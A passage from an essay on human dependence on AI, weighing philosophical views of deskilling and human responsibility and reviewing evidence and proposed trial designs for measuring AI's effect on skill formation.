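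People who take the universe's point of view have the least reason to object to humans becoming dependent on machines they do not control. Sutton could welcome this dependence as part of his next stage, though Faggella would first ask whether the machines were conscious.

People who value intelligence for its results would judge dependence by how it affects people's lives. Suppose a hospital's doctors used to catch 80 of every 100 tumours. With AI they catch 90, but without it they would now catch only 60. The hospital catches 10 more when the AI is working and 20 fewer when it isn't, so on average it catches more tumours than before unless the system is down more than a third of the time, and no supplier is that unreliable. But this average leaves out the chance that every hospital loses the same service in the same week, perhaps because of a war, when no doctors elsewhere still have the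 skills to help.

If intelligence is good only when it serves good ends, it matters what the machines use their 300 units for. It also matters what abilities people have lost, because somebody has to judge whether the ends are good, and people who rely on machines for moral judgement as well as arithmetic would be poorly placed to do that.

Others would say that the total is the wrong thing to count. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that in October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. On a view like this, the machines' extra 200 units can't make up for people no longer taking responsibility for their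 own decisions.

This view can lead to worse decisions. If a machine judged better than any doctor when to operate, insisting that a doctor decide would sometimes kill patients. One can accept that risk when deciding whether to go to war and still reject it for a routine diagnosis. A person can also remain responsible for choices she makes with a great deal of help, as patients do when they take a surgeon's advice.

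### Evidence over years

Nobody yet knows what ten years of using AI does to a person's skills. The randomised trials lasted from minutes to a few school sessions and used models that are now old. Newer systems can do a whole job from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to harm learning more, because people no longer have to think about what to ask.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the limits of the two main sources of evidence. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies can see what huge numbers of people ask, but not what they can do alone afterwards. The paper does not conclude that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the evidence so far would not justify that conclusion.

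Longer experiments will be difficult because people in the comparison group may not stay away from AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In another, with stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Those sessions lasted little more than an hour, and very few schools could keep half their pupils away from AI for five years.

Hospitals could test this more easily. They could introduce an AI system at different sites on randomly chosen dates and test every doctor without it twice a year. If doctors did worse on these tests soon after the system arrived, whatever the date, a busy winter could not explain the decline. The hospitals could then have some doctors work without AI for a month and measure how much of their skill returned.
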